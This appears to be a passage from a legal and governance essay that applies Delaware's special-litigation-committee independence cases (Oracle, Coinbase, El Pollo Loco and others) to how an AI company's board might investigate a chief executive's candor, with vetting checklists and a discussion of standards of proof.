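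At the first step, the committee must show that its members were independent, acted in good faith, investigated reasonably, and had reasonable grounds for their conclusions. The procedure resembles summary judgment, in which a judge decides a matter without a trial because the important facts are not genuinely in dispute. The committee therefore fails if the record leaves a material question open on any of these points, even if the judge does not find that a member was biased.

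Courts ordinarily presume that directors are independent, and a shareholder who disagrees must come forward with facts. A special litigation committee (SLC), however, must prove its own members' independence, as H2O's casebook introduction *Zapata Corp. v. Maldonado* (2025) notes. One reason, given by Delaware's chief justice, Seitz (2022), in *Diep v. Trimaran Pollo Partners, L.L.C.*, is that a conflicted board appoints the committee, whose members must then scrutinize the people who appointed them. The committee also knows its members' ties, which a shareholder would have to uncover. And it usually wants to stop a case that a judge has already found plausible enough to proceed.

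Committees still try to claim the ordinary presumption. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen’s Big Law Ties May Haunt Coinbase Case* reports that the committee at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, stressed this presumption when asking to end a suit against the company's directors. Chancellor McCormick (2026), who heads the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for company disputes, replied in *Adam Grabski ex rel. Coinbase Global, Inc., v. Marc Andreessen, et al* that a special litigation committee "is not entitled to any favorable presumptions".

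If the committee passes the first step, the judge may, but need not, take a second step and use the court's own business judgment to decide whether the suit should end. Seitz wrote that a judge should refuse dismissal if the committee has met the formal criteria but the result "does not appear to satisfy its spirit", or if dismissal would end a grievance that deserves more attention for the company's sake. The judge also considers law and public policy. This review can be lenient in practice. In the case before Seitz, the trial judge had asked whether an independent decision maker could reasonably accept the committee's result, and the Delaware Supreme Court found no fault with that.

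### Borrowing the test when no court will review the work

The Zapata test governs only motions to end derivative suits. A board that wants to know whether its chief executive misled it usually has no such suit before it, so no judge will examine its choice of investigators. The board could also argue for a looser standard because a committee that advises on an executive's candor, unlike an SLC, does not take away a claim that a shareholder had won the right to pursue.

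The first step is still worth borrowing, mainly because employees, investors and regulators are in much the same position as the judge. They cannot see what the investigators were thinking, but they can find out who the investigators were and what ties they had to the person under investigation. They have no equivalent of the second step, since nobody with the power to overrule the committee reviews the outcome afresh, so it matters more that the investigators are independent from the start.

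Investigating an executive's candor is also about as hard as the special litigation committee's task in *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*. In that case, Vice Chancellor Strine (2003) reasoned that refusing a colleague's proposal is easier than finding that the colleague has committed serious wrongdoing, and that a small committee bears the social pressure of that finding alone. He added that investigators' attitudes influence the course of an inquiry, and that the committee could not avoid judging what the accused directors had been thinking. Candor investigations nearly always depend on the same judgment about what the executive was thinking.

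A board that applies the standards from SLC cases to a candor investigation should also check for bias against the executive. In SLC cases that reach a judge under Zapata, the committee wants to end or settle the suit, so the shareholder looks for reasons a member might have been lenient. A candor committee can also be too harsh, so the board should scrutinize a director who lost an argument with the chief executive last year, or who works for a competitor, as closely as it would a friend of the chief executive.

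### Oracle: two professors with tenure

In December 2000 the software company Oracle forecast earnings of 12 cents a share for the quarter ending in February. In January, four of its directors sold stock at around $30 a share. Larry Ellison, the chief executive, sold about $894 million worth, or 2 percent of his holding. On March 1 Oracle announced earnings of 10 cents a share, and its stock fell 21 percent in a day, to under $17.

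Shareholders alleged that the four had traded on inside information. Ellison and the finance chief, Jeffrey Henley, blamed the shortfall on a weakening economy. They said Oracle had learned of it late because most of its sales closed in the last days of a quarter.

Oracle appointed two directors as its SLC, both tenured professors at Stanford University. Hector Garcia-Molina chaired the computer science department. Joseph Grundfest taught law and had served on the Securities and Exchange Commission. Both had joined the board after the trades. They earned $250 an hour for the committee work, less than they could have charged elsewhere, and offered to give up the pay if the court thought it compromised them.

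The committee's lawyers interviewed seventy witnesses and met with the committee thirty-five times. In its 1,110-page final report, the committee concluded that even an executive who had all the information inside Oracle that January would not have known that the company would miss its forecast.

The report disclosed that one defendant, Michael Boskin, was also a Stanford professor. It also disclosed that another, Donald Lucas, had given money to the university, including $50,000 in stock to the law school after Grundfest gave a speech at his request. The shareholders' lawyers then found a good deal more:

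- Boskin had taught Grundfest in the 1970s and kept in touch. Both were senior fellows and steering committee members at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.
- Lucas chaired that institute's advisory board, and its conference center bore his name. He had given Stanford $4.1 million of his own money, and a family foundation that he chaired had given $11.7 million.
- Ellison's medical foundation had paid or pledged nearly $10 million to Stanford. Around the time the professors were joining Oracle's board, he was publicly considering a large gift for a new program there. Stanford's proposed budget for it was $170 million.

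The committee answered that none of this could hurt its members. Stanford could not take away their tenure for recommending a suit, neither member raised money for the university, and Boskin was one of about 1,700 professors. It said they had not known about many of the donations. It also relied on earlier rulings that treated directors as independent unless an interested person dominated and controlled them.

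Strine accepted that neither man feared for his livelihood and that nobody controlled them, but he rejected control as the test. If two rich, strong-willed brothers sat on a board, he wrote, neither would control the other, yet no sensible person would let one investigate the other. He argued that "Homo sapiens is not merely homo economicus" and that directors belong to institutions where some things are "just not done". Courts, in his view, should not assume without proof that directors are unusually brave about breaking those norms.

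Strine acknowledged that Grundfest might have been tougher on Boskin than a stranger would have been. But he thought a person in Grundfest's position would have found it hard to assess Boskin's conduct without thinking about their connection. That person would have had to either bring serious legal trouble on an old teacher or risk appearing to do him a favor. Strine called this "an unacceptable risk of bias" and denied the committee's motion, though he made no finding that either professor had acted in bad faith.

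The professors claimed not to know about the donations, but this did not help show that they were independent. Strine doubted some of their claimed ignorance, given the name on the conference center, and thought Oracle should have checked for such ties before forming the committee. A committee that overlooks facts about its own members also gives people less reason to trust its findings.

### Coinbase: fifty investments and hundreds of emails

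Coinbase listed its shares on April 14, 2021. Directors and officers sold about $2.9 billion of stock that day, and the price dropped a month later after disappointing results. A shareholder, Adam Grabski, sued, alleging that they had traded on inside information and so avoided about $1.09 billion in losses. One defendant was Marc Andreessen, a Coinbase director who co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that sold more than $118.7 million of the stock.

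In the account given by Coinbase's special litigation committee (SLC), the defendants answered that they had not wanted to sell. The company's chief executive and an affiliate of Andreessen Horowitz sold just over 1 percent of their shares, and only after the company and its banker "pleaded with them" to supply stock for the listing, according to a filing quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Coinbase Directors Face Insider Suit for Now*.

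The SLC had two members. Kelly Kramer, a former finance chief of the network equipment maker Cisco, had no earlier relationship with Coinbase's directors or managers, and Grabski did not challenge her. He did challenge the other member, Gokul Rajaram, a technology executive and investor. Over ten months the committee reviewed about 60,000 documents, interviewed 21 witnesses, and produced a 332-page report that found no merit in the suit.

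Rajaram's connection to Andreessen went back to 2007, when Andreessen invested about $200,000 in Rajaram's start-up, Chai Labs, and joined its three-person advisory board. Rajaram testified that the company had used Andreessen's name to attract staff and investors. In 2010, while Andreessen sat on Facebook's board, Facebook bought Chai Labs for about $10 million, and Rajaram went to work at Facebook. His share of the sale came to nearly half of his net worth at the time.

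The more recent ties involved Firebolt Ventures, the fund Rajaram used for almost all his investments. Since 2019 he had invested alongside Andreessen Horowitz at least 50 times, and Andreessen Horowitz had led all but one of those rounds. Andreessen had personally invested $850,000 in Firebolt. The fund's website listed him and one of his partners among eleven backers who helped with "deal flow", the supply of companies to invest in.

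This continued while Rajaram was investigating Andreessen. He exchanged hundreds of emails with people at Andreessen Horowitz during the inquiry, and dozens contained referrals from one side to the other. The committee described many as form emails that Rajaram sent to numerous investors. But after one referral the firm's staff called him "our MVP!!!!", and in another email he asked them to keep him in mind as an investor in their deals.

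Rajaram testified that he did not even think about his dealings with the defendants and would have sued them without hesitation. The committee argued that a man worth about $400 million would not risk his reputation over co-investments he valued at $2 million to $4 million. It also argued that he had made the investments through his fund, and that the inquiry targeted Andreessen, not Andreessen Horowitz.

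McCormick rejected all three arguments. She found it hard to call the sum immaterial and saw no reason to separate Rajaram from his main investment vehicle or Andreessen from the firm that had made the trades. Rajaram's sworn testimony that he believed he was independent also did not settle the matter. Together, the ties raised a material question about his independence. Because the committee had only two members, doubt about one was enough to defeat its motion, and she did not reach the second step.

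The money is probably the weakest part of her reasoning, since $4 million is 1 percent of $400 million. The emails are more persuasive, because an investor whose business depends on invitations to other firms' deals has reason to avoid offending the firm that leads most of them, whatever he has earned from it so far.

McCormick also limited *Oracle*. Strine had remarked that anyone in Palo Alto who accused Ellison of insider trading would probably fear some social awkwardness. She called this a fair observation about society but not a rule of law. Neither fear of social awkwardness nor living in a place where the accused is powerful disqualifies a committee member. Andreessen's standing in Silicon Valley would not have disqualified Rajaram, but Rajaram's own history with him was a problem.

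She added that the committee's report presented "a compelling narrative" for the defendants and might ultimately prevail. That had happened at Oracle, where the remaining defendants won without a trial after Strine's ruling, for reasons that largely matched the professors' report. A committee with bad ties can still get the right answer, but others have to check its conclusion for themselves.

The reverse also happens. Years later, Oracle's shareholders sued over its purchase of the software company NetSuite, alleging that Ellison had forced Oracle to overpay. A new SLC investigated, tried to settle, and then handed the case back to the shareholders, which Delaware Litigation, a legal blog, called a "rare situation". The remaining defendants won after a ten-day trial, as the Delaware Supreme Court recounted. A committee's willingness to let a case against a powerful founder go ahead suggests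 that the committee was independent, but does not establish that the founder did anything wrong.

### Ties that judges have accepted

In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), Delaware's best-known ruling on friendship, a shareholder of Martha Stewart's media company argued that its directors could not fairly consider suing Stewart because they were her friends and moved in the same circles. The Delaware Supreme Court held that ordinary friendship was not enough. The shareholder needed facts suggesting that a director would rather risk their reputation than the relationship.

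The court in *Beam* presumed that the directors were independent, but noted that a special litigation committee would not get that presumption. So an investigator whose close friend is under investigation can rely on the ruling less than it first appears.

*Diep v. Trimaran*, in which Seitz wrote for the majority, is a better guide because the committee had the burden of proof and won. The case concerned the restaurant chain El Pollo Loco. In May 2015, its largest shareholder, an investment vehicle of Trimaran Capital, and three executives sold about $130 million of stock. Another shareholder alleged that the sellers knew price increases were driving customers away. The SLC concluded that the sellers could reasonably have blamed other causes for the weak sales, and it found too little evidence that inside information had prompted them to sell.

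Two of the SLC's three members knew Dean Kehler, a Trimaran founder and El Pollo Loco director who had recruited both of them to the board. William Floyd had served with him on a nursing school's thirty-member advisory board, which met three or four times a year. Carol Lynton was closer to him. She had studied with Kehler's wife and worked briefly with Kehler at an investment bank in the 1980s. She had dined with the couple about twenty times since then and once asked Kehler for business advice.

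Seitz acknowledged that Lynton's relationship was closer than one would ordinarily expect of an SLC member. But the committee had fully disclosed these ties at the outset. Its members had joined the board after the events, faced no liability, had no business dealings with the company and had significant reputations. Their lawyers had no prior relationship with El Pollo Loco. The third member, Douglas Babb, had no contested ties and agreed with the result. The majority thought Floyd and Lynton unlikely to sacrifice their reputations for Kehler. Justice Valihura dissented over whether they had prejudged the suit.

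The three committees are hard to fit under one rule. Strine conceded that Delaware's decisions on independence were "less than wholly consistent", and someone could fairly ask why a former student fails the independence test when a friend who shared twenty dinners passes. Part of the explanation is disclosure, and part is whether the relationship was still active. Lynton's work with Kehler had ended decades earlier, and the trial judge thought that a friendship built mostly around their now-grown children was unlikely to produce awkward encounters afterward. By contrast, Grundfest still belonged to the same institute as Boskin and Lucas, and Rajaram was asking for deals.

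The size of the committee also affects the risk. A sole member must be "above reproach", an older standard that Seitz thought suited mainly one-member committees. On a committee of two, one member's ties can discredit the whole inquiry. Having a third member with no ties helped El Pollo Loco, but a board should not rely on one independent member to make up for two compromised ones.

### Delaware's 2025 amendments

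In 2025 Delaware amended its corporation statute, which Bloomberg Government said generally weakened judicial review of self-dealing. If the board of a company listed on a stock exchange finds that a director meets the exchange's independence rules, courts must now strongly presume that the director is disinterested in a transaction to which he or she is not a party. A challenger needs substantial and specific facts to overcome that presumption.

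The amendments do not change the Zapata test or mention SLCs. They also exempt suits pending in mid-February 2025, so they did not apply to the Coinbase case. A future committee at a listed company may try to rely on the new presumption. A judge would then have to reconcile it with the rule that an SLC must prove its own independence, and the result is hard to predict.

The amendments change little for an AI company investigating candor. The presumption does not cover companies without listed shares. Exchange rules mostly concern a director's ties to the company, but a committee investigating candor needs to know about ties to the executive under investigation. A statutory presumption also could not persuade skeptical employees that a director who invests with the chief executive can judge the chief executive fairly.

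### Lawyers with other clients

In these investigations, lawyers collect the documents, question most of the witnesses and draft the conclusions. McCormick noted that courts welcome this as long as the directors stay actively engaged, and that advisers must therefore meet the same standard of independence as the committee.

Coinbase's special litigation committee interviewed seven firms and chose Wilson Sonsini, a leading Silicon Valley law firm. The firm had handled the 1995 share offering of Netscape, which Andreessen co-founded, and had represented him personally in lawsuits in the 2000s. Its conflict check found no open work for him, but it did find current work for businesses affiliated with him and three other defendants, including general fund advice for Andreessen Horowitz. Wilson Sonsini told the committee about these matters, estimated the total fees at about $800,000 and said the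 matters would not affect its independence.

During the investigation, Wilson Sonsini represented Andreessen Horowitz in at least ten financing rounds that raised more than $700 million. The lawyers advising the committee did not work on those rounds and received no updates about them. Joseph Slights, a former Delaware judge who had ruled on cases against prominent Silicon Valley figures, led the committee's team. He testified that he would have had no qualms about recommending a suit, and Grabski did not challenge his independence.

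McCormick did not need to decide whether Wilson Sonsini was independent, but she called it "suboptimal" that the firm advised Andreessen Horowitz on several deals during an investigation into its trades. She also dismissed as conjecture Grabski's claim that the law firm had an ideological conflict. Baker Botts' *Delaware Ruling Provides Guidance in Derivative Litigation, Underscores Texas Procedural Differences* advises boards to vet their lawyers and financial advisers as carefully as committee members.

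The firm still had an interest in keeping a valuable client, even though separating the teams protected confidential information and Slights's record was reassuring. A conflict check on the first day also goes out of date. It would have been better if the firm had told the committee about each new matter for Andreessen Horowitz as it came in, and better still if it had turned those matters down. Oracle's committee had less to explain. Its lawyers, Simpson Thacher, also represented another company where Lucas was a director, but they had billed that company less than $50,000 for current work and about $62,000 for advice in 1996 and 1997, and the shareholders did not object.

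### Applying the test to AI boards

Suppose a chief executive returns after a failed dismissal and helps negotiate the membership of the new board, which then investigates him. In two Delaware cases, the courts did not treat recruitment by a defendant as disqualifying on its own. Lucas and Boskin had recruited the Oracle professors, and Kehler had recruited Floyd and Lynton. But those defendants had recruited ordinary directors before any committee existed, while the new directors here would owe their seats to the settlement that reinstated the chief executive. Such a board could add a director who had no part in the negotiations and have that person lead the investigation.

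Shared investments are likely to be common where founders and directors also back start-ups. The Coinbase ruling suggests looking at who brings whom into deals, as well as the size of a stake. A director whose fund depends on the chief executive for introductions has a current tie, even if the fund has never made a profit from them. So does a director whose start-up hopes to win the AI company as a customer. Selling the stake might not remove the tie, because the director may still want the next introduction. The director should at least promise to stop all dealings during the inquiry, but could still hope to resume them afterward.

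Many people who understand advanced AI have studied, published or worked together. Under McCormick's reading, belonging to the same small field no more disqualifies a director than living in Palo Alto does. But a director's position resembles Grundfest's if the chief executive supervised their doctorate, hired them into their first research job or funds their laboratory. A nonprofit director can have such ties without owning any shares.

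In a hybrid company, the same people may sit on the nonprofit's board and the company's board. They have heard the same briefings and voted on the same releases, so if the allegation is that the chief executive misled them before one of those votes, they are witnesses. They may also prefer to conclude that they were deceived rather than that they weren't paying attention. A director who sits on only one board may be less compromised, but the committee then needs written authority to obtain records and staff time from both organizations. It should also have the final word on its findings, as Oracle's special litigation committee had full power to decide without going back to the board.

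### The objection that everyone in AI has ties

A director may object that this rules out everyone qualified, because anyone who understands AI well enough to investigate its leaders has worked with them, competed with them or taken their money.

Oracle's committee similarly warned that a ruling against it would discourage companies from recruiting professors. Strine called this "overwrought". If Stanford alone had 1,700 professors, he wrote, there must be many more on the west coast at institutions with fewer ties to Oracle. Seitz quoted an earlier ruling that it would be "strained and artificial" to require directors to be strangers. Under both answers, boards can still choose from a large group of people who know the subject of an investigation only slightly, or by reputation, and owe them nothing.

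The objection is stronger for AI than it was for Oracle. Few people have run a large AI laboratory, and nearly all of them have worked for one of a handful of competitors. But most candor questions don't require that experience. To decide whether an executive knew on Tuesday about a test result that the board didn't receive until Friday, an investigator mainly needs skill with documents and witnesses. A retired judge or an auditor may have more of that skill than a machine learning researcher.

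Some questions do need technical knowledge, such as whether a failed safety test was serious enough to report to the board. A committee without that knowledge might rely on employees who report to the executive under investigation. It can instead hire its own technical adviser, check that person's ties as well, and get the opinion in writing so that other experts can challenge it. An adviser with some ties is less of a problem than a committee member with the same ties, because the adviser doesn't vote.

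If the board has no suitable director, it can appoint one. Zapata's board did, and the court was willing to consider the new directors' work even though the defendants had chosen them. This takes time, and a newcomer will know little about the company, but not having been there during the disputed events is mostly an advantage for an investigator.

### Checking ties before the work begins

Coinbase learned that its committee had failed nearly three years after the suit began and almost a year after the committee had asked to end it. Baker Botts says that Texas, where Coinbase has since reincorporated, lets a company ask a court at the outset whether its chosen directors are independent. The court must hold a hearing within 45 days and rule within 75. The ruling then binds later proceedings unless significant new facts emerge. The firm presents this as a selling point for Texas. Any board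 can check independence early, though, by having a lawyer with no other role in the matter examine the candidates' ties before the investigation starts.

Before appointing a director to investigate, the board should get written answers to these questions:

- Has the candidate, or any business or fund they run, invested, traded or shared deals with the subject or the subject's companies? Are any dealings continuing, and will the candidate stop them?
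- Did the subject ever teach, hire, fund or promote the candidate, or help to sell the candidate's company?
- Do they share a university, charity or research institute, and does either of them give it money or raise money for it?
- Who proposed the candidate for the board, did the subject have a say, and what did the subject tell the candidate about the allegation?
- Did the candidate take part in the disputed events, or vote on the basis of what the subject told the board?
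- Does the candidate work for a competitor of the subject, or have a grievance against them?
- If the answers became public, which would surprise the company's staff?

The last question covers ties that the candidate considers trivial, as Rajaram considered his. In February 2026, McCormick ordered the committee to release the transcripts of Rajaram's and Slights's depositions. She rejected the argument that witnesses would be less forthcoming if their testimony might become public, Bloomberg Tax reported in *Coinbase Told to Disclose Depositions From Insider Trading Case* (2026).

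For the committee's lawyers, the questions differ somewhat:

- Did the committee choose the firm itself, without the subject or the company's general counsel narrowing the field, and can only the committee dismiss it?
- Did the conflict check cover the subject's funds, start-ups, family foundations and close business partners, as well as the subject by name?
- How much has the firm earned from the company, the subject and those affiliates over the past several years, and what work does it hope to win from them?
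- Will the firm refuse new work from them until the investigation ends? If it won't, will it report each new matter to the committee before accepting it?
- Did the firm advise on any decision under investigation, including an earlier attempt to remove the subject?
- Which interviews will committee members attend? Oracle's members took part in several important ones, including those of the accused directors.
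- Has the firm checked the accountants, computer forensics specialists and technical experts it plans to hire in the same way?

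## What to investigate and how much proof to require

Once a board has investigators without ties to the chief executive, it must tell them in writing what to find out. Boards usually adopt this instruction, called the mandate, as a formal resolution. If the board asks the wrong question, even good investigators can spend months on an answer it can't use.

### Three questions that sound alike

A board may want to know whether earlier directors acted properly, whether the executive broke the law, or whether the executive misled directors. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others.

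Directors can follow a careful process and still dismiss an executive who told them the truth, because someone else deceived them, or they can act hastily and be right. WilmerHale's published findings at OpenAI mostly concerned the old board's conduct, so readers can learn little from them about whether Altman had been candid.

Whether an executive broke the law can also be a separate question from whether they were candid. An executive who tells the directors about a plan to ignore an export rule, and gets their approval, has been candid about breaking the law. Keeping the board underinformed, on the other hand, may not be illegal, since Delaware's courts haven't decided how far an executive's duty to inform the board goes. A legal claim can also fail for reasons unrelated to whether its allegations are true, as Musk's did when jurors found that he had sued too late.

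The answer can also depend on how the question is worded. Chandler (2010) reviewed an investigation at iGov, a small government contractor, in *Craig London, et al. v. Michael Tyrrell, et al*. iGov's finance chief, Michael Tyrrell, had given a lender one profit forecast and the firm valuing iGov's stock a much lower one. He then received stock options priced on that valuation. The investigating committee reduced the dispute to whether a finance chief may have one forecast for borrowing and setting goals and a lower one for valuing the company, and almost anyone would say yes to that. The committee needed to find out whether Tyrrell believed the figures he gave the valuer.

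A better question for a candor investigation is whether a particular executive, between specified dates, told the board anything false or misleading, or withheld anything the board needed for a decision. If so, the investigators should determine what the executive knew at the time. If the board also wants its own conduct reviewed, it should ask for separate findings, and perhaps hire someone else to make them.

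### Writing the mandate

The board of Baker Hughes, an oilfield services company, gave its special litigation committee a mandate worth copying. Shareholders alleged that the company's controlling owner, General Electric (GE), had forced it into deals in 2018 that favored GE. The committee's only member was a director, Gregory Ebel. *In re Baker Hughes, a GE Company, Derivative Litigation* (Will, 2023) reports that the board gave him its full authority over the matter and made his decisions final and binding on the company. He could hire his own lawyers and financial advisers at the company's expense, and officers and employees had to give him whatever information he requested.

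A candor mandate needs the same powers and a few more. The period it covers should start well before the first disputed statement and end after the last one, so investigators can see what the executive had learned by the first statement and whether the executive later corrected anything.

A board resolution can require employees to cooperate with an investigation, but other people can refuse. James Mulva, whom GE had placed on the Baker Hughes board, declined to answer questions about GE's internal deliberations. He also had no emails to hand over because he had routinely deleted them for thirty years. Ebel relied on emails from GE's other directors and on internal communications that GE agreed to provide. The mandate should require investigators to record each refusal and the evidence they used instead.

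An investigation can be expensive. Ebel and his advisers spent more than 6,300 hours, which would cost more than $6.3 million at an assumed $1,000 an hour. An inquiry into a handful of statements should need much less. Neither the chief executive nor the finance department should approve the bills, partly because itemized legal bills can reveal which employees have talked to the investigators.

Investigators also need permission to follow new leads. Ebel looked into whether GE had tried to undermine the directors who negotiated with it, though the shareholders had not alleged this. iGov's committee, by contrast, refused to look at a grant of 25,000 options to Tyrrell's successor. He had since left and could no longer exercise the options, so the committee saw no point in spending money to investigate.

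Chandler thought this was a mistake. Tyrrell had told the valuer to leave out a Department of Homeland Security contract because iGov had not yet formally won it. iGov formally won the contract in March 2007, but when its directors approved the grant that May, they declared that nothing material had changed since the old valuation. A few questions about the grant might have tested whether Tyrrell meant what he said. Before leaving out a minor matter, investigators should consider whether a quick look at it would help them judge a serious one.

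Only the committee should be able to narrow the inquiry, and it should write down its reasons. Directors who worry that an open mandate will never end can ask for a target date and progress updates, as long as they don't ask what witnesses have said.

The mandate should also name someone other than the subject to handle practical matters. Ebel asked Lorenzo Simonelli, the chairman and chief executive of Baker Hughes and a defendant in the suit, when new directors might join the board. In one email, he told Simonelli that an interview had a "good outcome". Ebel testified that he meant only that the interview had gone ahead despite Italy's pandemic lockdown. Will believed him but wrote that some of the messages should not have been sent.

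### Taking one statement at a time

The charge that a chief executive isn't candid is too broad to prove or answer. Investigators should break it into individual statements and omissions and examine each one using the same steps.

Suppose an AI company's directors have resolved not to release any model until an outside laboratory approves it. On June 12 they vote to release a new model on June 19. In August the head of safety complains that just before the vote, the chief executive told the directors that the laboratory had approved the model, and that this was untrue.

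The investigators first try to establish exactly what the chief executive said. The minutes read "management reported that safety testing is complete." One director's handwritten note reads "lab cleared it." Another director remembers hearing that the laboratory was "happy." These are three different claims, and the last is so vague that it could hardly be false. The investigators record all three and rely on the note, because its author wrote it during the meeting and had no quarrel with the chief executive at the time.

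Then they establish when she spoke and to whom. She spoke to five of the seven directors on June 12, minutes before the vote. The two absent directors read only the meeting minutes, so they received a vaguer claim than the others heard.

Next they establish what was true on June 12. The laboratory had approved the model in a letter of June 5, but engineers retrained it on June 9, and under the laboratory's contract each approval covers only the version it tested. The laboratory had not seen the version the board was about to release. The chief executive's statement was therefore false, or at best a half-truth.

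On June 10 the head of safety wrote to her that the new version needed another test, which would take two weeks. She replied, "Let's discuss." As evidence of what she knew, the exchange proves that she received the warning, but not that she accepted it.

The investigators decide whether the statement mattered by looking at what the directors did. The directors' resolution required the laboratory's approval, and in February they had delayed another release because it did not have that approval. These actions are better evidence than the directors' answers would be if they were asked in September whether they would have cared.

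The investigators also check whether the chief executive corrected what she had told the directors. On June 16 the laboratory emailed to ask when it would receive the new version. She forwarded the email to the head of engineering and told the directors nothing. If she had told them before June 19, an honest mistake would have been more plausible, and they could still have stopped the release.

Finally, they ask the chief executive for her explanation and test it. She says the head of engineering told her the retraining was minor, so she thought the June 5 approval still applied. The head of engineering confirms the conversation, which would make the chief executive's statement an honest mistake. But the investigators also have a June 11 email in which she told a customer that the new version was "going back to the lab next week for approval." They show her the email in case she can explain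 it. If she can't, they can find that she probably knew her statement to the board was false.

Without the email to the customer, the investigators should report that the statement was false and important, but that the evidence doesn't establish whether she knew it was false. That is different from finding that she was honest, and a board may respond to the two findings differently.

### How sure the investigators must be

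Most civil courts treat a fact as proved if it is more likely true than not. This standard is called the balance of probabilities or, in the United States, preponderance of the evidence. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. No general rule sets the standard for a company's internal investigation, so the board should choose one in the mandate, before anyone knows which choice would help the executive.

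The balance of probabilities is the better standard, though there is a decent argument for a stricter one, since a finding of dishonesty can end a career. Criminal courts accept that many guilty people will go free in order to keep innocent people out of prison. A board that applied the criminal standard would have to keep relying on executives who had probably misled it. Investigators can still be cautious when using the balance of probabilities. Few executives would forge a letter from a laboratory, so investigators need stronger evidence to conclude that one probably did than to conclude that one probably exaggerated.

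A board that must decide whether to trust its chief executive should ask the investigators for their best judgment of what happened. Judges who review a special litigation committee require less. Will noted that a committee's conclusion can be reasonable without being correct, and did not decide for herself whether the shareholders' claims had merit.

Intent and materiality need separate findings because intent depends on what the executive knew and meant, while materiality depends on what the directors needed for their decision. For example, an executive may lie about why she missed a dinner with the directors. The lie is deliberate and may lose her the board's trust, but it affects no decision. An executive may also innocently repeat a wrong test result that leads the board to approve a dangerous release, which calls for better checking.

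If investigators don't separate how important a matter was from whether the executive knew about it, they may reason that it was so important that the executive must have known. That inference is sometimes fair, but they should state it explicitly so that the executive can answer it. They should also distinguish an executive who knew a statement was false from one who didn't care whether it was true, and from one who should have checked. Only the first told a deliberate lie, but all three fall short of what a board is entitled to expect.

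Separate findings also make it easier to see how doubts combine. Suppose the investigators think it 95 percent likely that the statement about the laboratory was false. If it was false, they think it 75 percent likely that the chief executive knew, and if she knew, 90 percent likely that it mattered to the vote. The chance that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.75 × 0.90, or about 64 percent.

If the probability were 70 percent at each step, the chance that all three parts were true would be only 34 percent. Investigators who then wrote that she had "knowingly misled the board about something important" would probably be wrong, even though each part of the sentence looked likely by itself. Before signing such a sentence, they should ask whether the whole sentence is more likely than not to be true.

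### When several doubtful incidents form a pattern

Critics of an executive often have several incidents, none of them conclusive, and call them a pattern. Suppose there are five, and each is 60 percent likely to be a knowing misstatement. Each then has a 40 percent chance of being innocent. If the incidents are independent, so that learning the truth about one would not change the odds on the others, the chance that all five are innocent is 0.4 to the fifth power:

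0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.01024, or about 1 percent.

The investigators can be almost certain that the executive knowingly misled the board at least once, but not about any particular occasion. They also shouldn't conclude that all five incidents were deliberate, because the chance of that is 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 8 percent. Investigators who judged each incident separately on the balance of probabilities would find all five proved, and would very probably be wrong about at least one.

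Investigators who assess one statement at a time can also miss a pattern. If each of five statements is 40 percent likely to be deliberately misleading, the investigators will find none proved. Yet the chance that all five are innocent is again only about 8 percent. They should therefore make a separate finding about the whole series after they finish with the individual statements.

This reasoning fails if the five incidents rest on one witness. Suppose a former executive describes five private conversations, nobody kept a record, and the 60 percent is how likely the investigators think it is that this witness is reliable. If the witness is reliable, all five misstatements happened; otherwise, there is no evidence for any of them. The chance that all five are innocent is therefore about 40 percent, and a sixth account from the same person would barely change it.

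Most real cases fall in between. If three of the incidents come from that witness, one from an email and one from a recording, the board has three independent sources, and the chance of complete innocence is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6 percent. Five employees who all heard a story from the same colleague count as one source. The old OpenAI board relied heavily on Sutskever, so the strength of its "pattern" depends largely on how many of its examples other people or documents could confirm.

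Incidents can also be linked in ways that favor the executive. Perhaps the same assistant drafted all five briefings and misread the same spreadsheet, or the critics picked the five worst statements out of hundreds. A chief executive who makes 500 factual statements to the board over two years, and is honestly wrong about 1 percent of them, will make five false statements.

To check for this, investigators can sample statements that nobody complained about and see whether the errors mostly favor the executive. Honest mistakes should sometimes hurt the person who makes them. At iGov, the plaintiffs alleged that Tyrrell had updated the valuer's forecast for bad news that arrived after the valuation date but had left out the good news. If that was true, carelessness would be a poor explanation for the omission.

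The percentages in these examples are judgments, so investigators shouldn't publish them as measurements. They illustrate how much a conclusion depends on the incidents being independent.

### Two investigations that judges rejected

When Delaware judges apply the Zapata test to special litigation committees, they explain what an adequate investigation requires. In the iGov case, Chandler wrote that a committee must investigate every theory in the complaint and explore the facts and sources that bear on its central allegations. The committee also can't accept the defendants' version of disputed facts without checking it against independent sources.

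iGov's committee broke the rule about checking. In August 2006 Tyrrell had sent the lender and the valuer the same forecast, which showed an operating profit of about $3 million. After the valuer's draft put iGov's worth at $5.5 million, Tyrrell told the firm that this was probably too high and sent it a new forecast of $1.8 million. The final valuation was $4.7 million. In December he sent the lender a forecast of $3.1 million. The next month he and two other directors approved a plan that gave the three of them 180,000 options.

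The committee interviewed twelve witnesses over four months and spoke to Tyrrell several times. He told its members that the low forecast was the realistic one, and that he used the higher ones to motivate staff and reassure the lender. They believed this account, under which only the valuer was using the realistic number. Chandler noted that Tyrrell's emails suggested he thought the higher figures achievable, but the committee did not seem to have questioned him thoroughly about them, or to have asked other managers whether they knew that their targets were unrealistic.

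The committee also hired its own valuation firm, which put the shares at $5.24 to $5.39 on the day the directors adopted the plan and at $3.90 to $4.15 three months earlier. The committee concluded from those figures and its members' own experience that the option price of $4.92 a share was fair. But the firm had worked from another of Tyrrell's forecasts, so the check depended on the person under investigation. The committee never explained why the majority had removed two directors from the board three days after one of them objected to the valuation, and it got the date of the removal wrong.

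Chandler let the suit continue, in part because both committee members had ties to Tyrrell. He did not decide whether Tyrrell had manipulated the forecasts, and he acknowledged that the defendants might have had defensible reasons for some of their choices.

The investigator in the other case was independent. *Sutherland v. Sutherland* (Lamb, 2008) concerned a family lumber business whose shareholder Martha Sutherland accused her brothers Perry and Todd of charging personal expenses to the companies. The companies appointed an accountant, Bryan Jeffrey, as a one-man committee. He did a good deal of work, including reviewing records for 78 flights, and concluded that the companies should drop the suit.

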